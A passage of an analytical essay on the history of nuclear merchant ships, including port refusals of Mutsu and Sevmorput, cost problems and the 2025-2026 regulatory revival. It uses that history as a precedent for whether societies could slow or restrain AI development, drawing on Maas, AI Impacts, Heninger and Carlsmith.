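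Japan's government based its experimental ship Mutsu at Ominato, on a bay in the north of Honshu where fishermen farmed scallops. In August 1974 the fishermen, who feared for their catch and its reputation, blockaded the ship with their boats, but it slipped out to sea in bad weather to test its reactor. On 1 September, with the reactor at little more than one percent of full power, radiation began to escape through a gap in the shielding. The leak was small and injured nobody, but the American company Westinghouse had warned of such a leak after reviewing the design. The fishermen then kept Mutsu from returning until mid-October, when the government promised to find it another home port. Repairs and the search for a port took up most of the next 15 years. Mutsu completed its nuclear trials in the early 1990s, and the government retired it before it had carried any commercial cargo.

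Mutsu needed no foreign permission to use its home port, so neither liability treaties nor port-entry agreements can explain what happened. Local opposition began before the leak, and the leak gave people good reason to distrust official assurances. However, Mutsu provides little evidence about cost, because it never operated commercially.

The Soviet Sevmorput, a large cargo ship that could break ice about a metre thick, was the first ship built to the 1981 safety code for nuclear merchant ships. Its state-owned operator received it at the end of 1988, less than three years after the Chernobyl disaster. When it reached the Soviet Far East, Vladivostok and three other ports refused to admit it after popular protests, and dockers would not handle its cargo. Vladivostok relented in March 1989. A year later Canada refused to let the ship call at Vancouver, saying the city's evacuation and emergency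 plans were inadequate for a reactor accident. Better planning could in principle have met this more official objection.

Sevmorput then worked mainly on an Arctic route between Murmansk and Dudinka, where it could use domestic ports and its ability to break ice was valuable. Its later interruptions had less to do with fear. Protest had closed ports to it for a time, but a lack of profitable work kept it idle for much longer. Refuelling delays laid it up in the late 1990s, and it stopped again in 2007 because there was too little demand for the barges it carried. It returned to service in 2016 after a refit. For much of the period until it last carried cargo in 2023, its voyages were subsidised or chartered, and its operator planned to replace it with a conventional ship.

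### How access and cost affected each other

Port refusals and high costs partly caused each other. A ship that cannot enter some ports loses cargoes and makes more voyages empty, and its owner has to pay people to negotiate its visits. Shipowners are then less likely to order one, and with fewer ships there are fewer owners to share the cost of training and servicing. With only one or two nuclear merchant ships at sea, governments also had little reason to ratify a treaty or write detailed rules for them. Handrlica puts the commercial disappointment of nuclear ships first among the reasons the 1962 convention failed.

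For Savannah, the direct cost of gaining access to ports was fairly small. Even if the shore staff had spent its whole budget on it, that would have been only about a fifth of the ship's extra cost. The full cost was higher, because the ship also lost cargo when ports were closed to it, and GAO did not estimate that loss. But Savannah lost money even on busy routes in Europe and the Mediterranean, where it had regular access, so cost better explains the American decision.

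The effects of port access and cost are harder to separate in the German case. Difficulties with ports limited what Otto Hahn could do and made the minister hesitate over a successor. A German nuclear fleet needed open ports, but they probably would not have been enough, because a ship with a reactor cost much more to build and no German shipowner was ready to pay the extra.

### Nuclear merchant ships in late 2026

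Interest in nuclear merchant ships has revived because a reactor could drive a large ship without emitting greenhouse gases. In April 2025 South Korea, the United States and several shipping and nuclear bodies submitted *Revision of the Code of Safety for Nuclear Merchant Ships* (2025) to the IMO, arguing that the 1981 code was outdated and a barrier to new technology. The international federation of transport workers' unions was among their supporters, although crews and dockers had caused trouble for earlier nuclear ships.

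The IMO agreed in June 2025 to revise its code for nuclear ships. The old code assumes a pressurised-water reactor whose steam drives the ship directly. Cruise Ship Portal's *IMO agrees to shape regulations for nuclear powered ships* (2025) reports that the new version must also allow for other reactor types and electric propulsion. In January 2026 an IMO sub-committee drew up a work plan, which was due to go to the Maritime Safety Committee for approval in May. Under the plan, the IMO would adopt the revised code and changes to the SOLAS chapter in 2030, but Air Freight News' *IMO advances plan to update regulations for nuclear ships* (2026) notes that this date may move and that members disagree about how to revise the code.

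Classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and check that they meet them, have moved faster. In November 2026 the British society Lloyd's Register approved rules for nuclear-powered ships and offshore units. The rules set safety goals without prescribing a type of reactor, according to Ship & Bunker's *LR Approves Rules to Support Nuclear Power Integration in Shipping* (2026). Lloyd's Register had already given approval in principle to a car carrier designed for the South Korean company Hyundai Glovis. The ship would carry about 7,000 cars and have a molten salt reactor, which uses hot liquid salt instead of pressurised water. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear-powered ship conceptual designs approved* (2026) also reports that the American Bureau of Shipping approved a design for fitting a reactor into a cargo ship's propulsion system.

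An approval in principle means a classification society sees no fundamental obstacle in an early design. It does not license anyone to build or operate the ship. Morgan (2026), in *Nuclear Ships Just Cleared Three Design Reviews*, counted three such approvals between June and late July 2026, but thought nuclear ships might still be decades from trading between ports. No shipowner appears to have ordered a nuclear ship by late 2026.

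Access to ports remains unsettled. In June 2026 Core Power, the shipping company Maersk, Lloyd's Register and the Port of Rotterdam published a joint study of what ports would need to do before nuclear ships could visit, according to World Nuclear News' *Report looks into next steps for port calls for nuclear-powered ships* (2026). Rotterdam is better prepared than most ports on liability, because the Netherlands ratified the 1962 convention and in 1973 passed a law that extended similar rules to ships from countries outside it. In 2019 Handrlica found that the law was still valid. Elsewhere, a nuclear ship would probably need country-by-country agreements like Otto Hahn's, because the 1962 convention is still not in force and the IMO's new code will cover safety but not compensation.

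## What the ships can show about declining or slowing AI

Nuclear merchant ships have been possible for more than sixty years, and almost nobody has used them. Researchers who ask whether societies could decline or slow advanced AI collect cases of this kind. Maas (2022), in *Paths Untaken*, defines technological restraint as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, looks for a narrower set of cases, in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but left it alone because of harms that would not directly affect them.

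Neither Maas's essay nor AI Impacts' list of cases mentions Savannah or Otto Hahn. Maas's nearest example is nuclear-powered aircraft, which governments abandoned because of risk and cost. Maas was also compiling a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, with a rating of how well each transfers to AI. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It also lists airships among the plausible cases still to be investigated.

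*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They cover early attempts to control the bomb, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules, but not merchant shipping. Hatz found that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly, because the differences show which policies would fail if copied.

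The closest published comparison is Wróbel's *A Tale of Two Disruptive Maritime Technologies* (2022), which draws lessons from nuclear ships for autonomous ones. Wróbel concludes that a new maritime technology needs a settled legal framework, public confidence in its safety and a credible prospect of profit. This advice is for people who want autonomous ships to succeed, but someone who wanted to slow a technology could try to prevent these conditions from being met. No published author appears to have applied lessons from nuclear ships to AI, so the comparison that follows is new and has not yet been open to criticism.

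### A working technology that went unused

The ships show that people don't always adopt a technology once it works. Both reactors ran for years, yet only four nuclear merchant ships have ever sailed, compared with the 300 nuclear ships once forecast for 1970.

The ships were abandoned without a ban. Governments refused Otto Hahn entry, each for its own reasons, and this was enough to make it a poor ore carrier. Uncertainty about the law can have a similar effect. Maas gives the example of mechanised sawmills, which investors in England avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

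This matters for AI because some opponents of a long pause in AI development argue that only a worldwide police state could enforce one. Jeffrey Heninger, who investigated AI Impacts' three cases, disagrees in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. None of the nuclear power plants that American companies started after 1978 was finished until 2023, largely because regulation had made new plants uneconomical. The rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger thinks these national rules also held back reactor research abroad, since new plants in other countries still use types of reactor developed before 1970. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and when regulation destroys one of these clusters, it usually does not reappear elsewhere.

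Nuclear merchant ships followed a similar course. After the United States and West Germany stopped, no other country built a fleet. Heninger's evidence mostly covers pauses of about 50 years, and the Western pause in nuclear shipping is now nearly that long. The pause may not be permanent, since Norwegian companies are backing new designs, including a nuclear-powered gas tanker, according to the Norwegian university NTNU.

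Limiting the use of a technology can also keep it expensive. Manufacturers usually cut the cost of a product by a constant fraction each time their total output doubles. Nuclear power plants followed this pattern until about 1970, according to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (Korzekwa, 2023). Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper and safer.

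Building four ships doubles the total built only twice, while building 300 would have doubled it about eight times. If each doubling cut the cost of a ship's reactor by 10 percent, an illustrative figure, the fourth reactor would cost 81 percent as much as the first, and the 300th about 42 percent. A reactor added about 60 percent to the estimated price of the proposed German ore carrier. At 42 percent of that cost, it would have added about 25 percent. The saving is large, but the nuclear ship would still have cost more to build than a conventional one, and someone would have had to pay for the earlier, more expensive nuclear ships.

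Maas also warns that when a state gives up a promising technology because of risk or cost, people later tend to assume that it could never have worked and that the state knew this. This mistake is easy to make about nuclear ships, although German and American planners still took them seriously in the mid-1970s.

But hindsight cannot explain GAO's figures, because auditors compiled them while Savannah was still sailing. Maas accepts that some technologies were dropped because people thought them unworkable or too expensive, and it is often hard to tell which ones. For example, Maas argues that early electric cars declined because people preferred petrol cars, which seemed more masculine and better for touring. The limited range of early batteries is at least as good an explanation.

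### A technology that did not pay

The opposing view is that the ships show only that people drop technologies that do not pay. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the general argument in *The future of AI is already written*, written for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They think a technology is easy to restrain when a substitute works about as well and costs little more. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity. But they argue that attempts to prevent a technology's development will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

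The ships fit this argument well. Oil was an excellent substitute for nuclear power in a merchant ship, though not in a submarine or an icebreaker. Wróbel points out that customers would not pay more to ship their cargo on a nuclear vessel.

AI Impacts' definition is a useful test, because it separates giving something up from never having wanted it. It has four conditions, and the people involved with the ships meet them to different degrees:

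| Condition | Shipping companies | American and West German governments | Governments that refused entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| They could expect to gain a lot | No | Some prestige and experience, mostly gained from one ship | No, because other ships could bring the cargo |
| They gave the technology up | Yes | Yes, after building one ship each | Yes, in their own ports |
| They did so because they feared harm | Mainly because of cost | Mainly because of cost in the US, less clear in West Germany | Often |
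| The harm would have fallen on others | Partly | Partly, in foreign ports | No, on their own people |

The clearest weakness of the ships as a precedent for declining or slowing AI is that there was little incentive to keep running them. AI Impacts estimates that the countries that resisted nuclear power gave up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, whereas Savannah lost money.

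The large tankers proposed in the 1970s are a better candidate. Each would have saved about $17 million of oil a year at 1974 prices, or more than $100 million in today's money. Ten would have saved over $1 billion a year, which reaches the bottom of AI Impacts' range. But these savings are the tankers' whole oil bill, and the owners would have had to pay for the reactors out of them.

It is also unclear who would have gained. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that even AI Impacts' own cases show strong resistance to temptation, because much of the benefit of nuclear power would have gone to the public as better health. The first buyer of a nuclear ship would have paid for training and servicing that later owners could share.

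The governments that refused the ships entry acted out of fear, mostly for their own harbours and citizens, and they gave up very little by refusing. The American and German governments were willing to put foreign ports at some risk.

Maas also lists features that seem to have made restraint easier in the past, including a long and uncertain path of development with no profitable uses along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion to the technology. The ships had the first two, since nuclear propulsion never made a profit on a merchant ship and one agency in each country could end the programme. Public aversion was strong in Japan and more mixed elsewhere. Maas finds all these features absent or weaker in AI.

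This makes the ships a poor precedent for giving up something valuable, but it does not prove that people never give up valuable technologies. The claim that people drop only what does not pay is circular if the only evidence that a technology had little value is that people dropped it. GAO's audit avoids this problem for Savannah, but few other cases have comparable evidence.

Barnett and colleagues use nuclear weapons as their main example of a technology that the world could not restrain. Heninger considers the evidence mixed, because only about ten countries have these weapons though many more could have built them. Maas counts 31 to 38 weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which ended without a bomb.

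Barnett and colleagues argue that nobody should want to delay full automation, but they also concede that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible. This concession is important because the dispute is about slowing AI as well as stopping it. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, rejects their determinism and argues that societies can still influence which technologies arrive first. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* is closer to Barnett and colleagues' position. It cites the printing press, which threatened scribes' income, and the Industrial Revolution. Both were useful enough to survive fierce opposition, unlike nuclear merchant ships.

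### What there is to gain from AI

AI differs from the ships most in how much people expect to gain from it. Nuclear merchant ships depended on public money, whereas private investors pay for much of AI's development. In early 2023, shortly after Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, Korzekwa estimated annual AI funding at roughly $100 billion. Korzekwa also expected companies to profit more easily from AI than from nuclear power or geoengineering.

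AI companies can also earn money at each stage of development. Wróbel notes that shipowners can add autonomous functions one at a time, but a reactor has to replace the whole engine at once. AI is more like the autonomous functions because developers can sell a chatbot or a coding tool while they work on something more capable.

Heninger replied that politicians do not know AI will bring enormous gains, only that someone is telling them so, as promoters of other technologies have done before. That was a reasonable point in 2023, but it has become weaker as AI has taken over more paid work. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, reports that some companies write very little of their code by hand and that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, wrote about 90 percent of its own code.

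Rivalry gives countries another incentive to develop advanced AI, because many governments fear what a rival could do with it. By contrast, a country that gave up nuclear merchant ships lost little if another country built them. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that restraint may still be possible, because each country's incentive to race may depend on what the other does. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

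In Carlsmith's example, two countries could each try to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. You have reason to race if the rival is racing, but if the rival is holding back, racing raises the risk by 40 percentage points.

Suppose surviving in a world led by your country is worth 1, surviving in a world that neither country dominates is worth *s*, and extinction is worth nothing. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 0.5, while mutual restraint is worth 0.9*s*. Restraint is the better choice if *s* is greater than about 0.56. Two stable outcomes are therefore possible, one in which both countries race and one in which neither does.

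The argument holds only if both governments believe in the danger. As Carlsmith acknowledges, a government that does not believe in it may race whatever the other side does. A country that held back because it believed in the danger would be protecting itself, so it would not be resisting a temptation in AI Impacts' sense. We can learn little about this kind of restraint from the nuclear ships, because nobody thought a merchant ship could destroy the country that launched it.

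### Ports, data centres and chips

Many governments could easily obstruct nuclear merchant ships at their ports. AI has no exact equivalent of a port, because a company can serve customers in another country over the internet, and anyone who obtains a copy of a model can send it across a border as a file.

Data centres are easier to obstruct. In the first quarter of 2026, American developers cancelled a record number of them amid local resistance, according to Heatmap Pro figures in PJ Media's *America Hates AI and Politicians Are Lining Up to Exploit That* (2026). Morgan Stanley analysts described public opposition as an emerging "binding constraint", particularly on data centres. Public aversion was among the features that seemed weaker for AI when Maas wrote in 2022, but it has since become harder to dismiss, at least in the United States.

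Communities make these local refusals separately and for their own reasons, as the ports did. But a data centre that one town rejects can go to another town and serve the same customers, while a ship that cannot enter Vancouver cannot deliver cargo there. Scattered refusals should therefore hurt AI less than they hurt Otto Hahn, unless they become so common that developers run out of good sites.

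Chips offer regulators more control than nuclear shipping did. Heninger notes that at several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work, so regulators would need the cooperation of only a few firms. Carlsmith also sees the supply of computing power as a significant source of leverage. Nuclear shipping had no such concentration, since several countries could build reactors and hulls, and hundreds of ports could each decide whether to admit the ships.

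Control over chips has limits, too. Chips are not radioactive and are harder to detect than uranium, although some of the work that Hatz reviews compares the two. Controls on training hardware also become much less useful once someone has released the trained model. Korzekwa adds that inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. A port authority, by contrast, would almost certainly notice a nuclear ship arriving.

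International control is harder still. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic that one government could restrain the companies within its borders, but there is no world government to restrain countries. The history of nuclear ships gives little reason for optimism, since governments failed to bring even a liability treaty for them into force.

### Development without deployment

Restricting the ships' use also restricted their development, because engineers learned from voyages and the ships earned nothing without them. West German designers kept working for years without a second ship, but they depended on public grants.

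AI developers can learn a lot from a model before they release it. Korzekwa was very uncertain how much limits on deployment would slow the development of dangerous systems, partly because the line between testing and deployment is blurred. Recent events give more reason to think the effect would be limited. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, 2026). A company can also use its models to write the software for their successors, so it could still learn from them if sales were banned.

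A ban on sales would matter more over a longer period. Large computers are expensive, and investors expect customers to pay for them eventually. A company that could not sell its best models would need patient investors or a government sponsor. The German ship programme ended despite having a government sponsor, but it offered nothing the sponsor urgently wanted. A government that considered AI vital to its security would be much less likely to lose interest.

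### One system or many

Restraint worked fairly well for nuclear ships even though Japan and the Soviet Union went ahead with theirs. The danger depended largely on how many nuclear ships there were and how often they entered port, so refusing others still reduced it. If each of *n* ships has a small, independent chance *p* of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly *np*. An accident is therefore about 75 times less likely with four ships than with 300. The damage from an accident would also be mostly local.

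Some harms from AI may grow in the same way, with more systems and more users. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and that developers will have to show that a system is reliable before anyone trusts it with important decisions. If they are right, governments would have time to restrict harmful uses as they appeared, and partial restraint like that placed on the ships could do a lot of good. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, argues that companies are racing and already give AI consequential work, and that a single case could cause a catastrophe.

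If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, stopping nine out of ten developers might only delay it. Korzekwa concludes that even restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough then.
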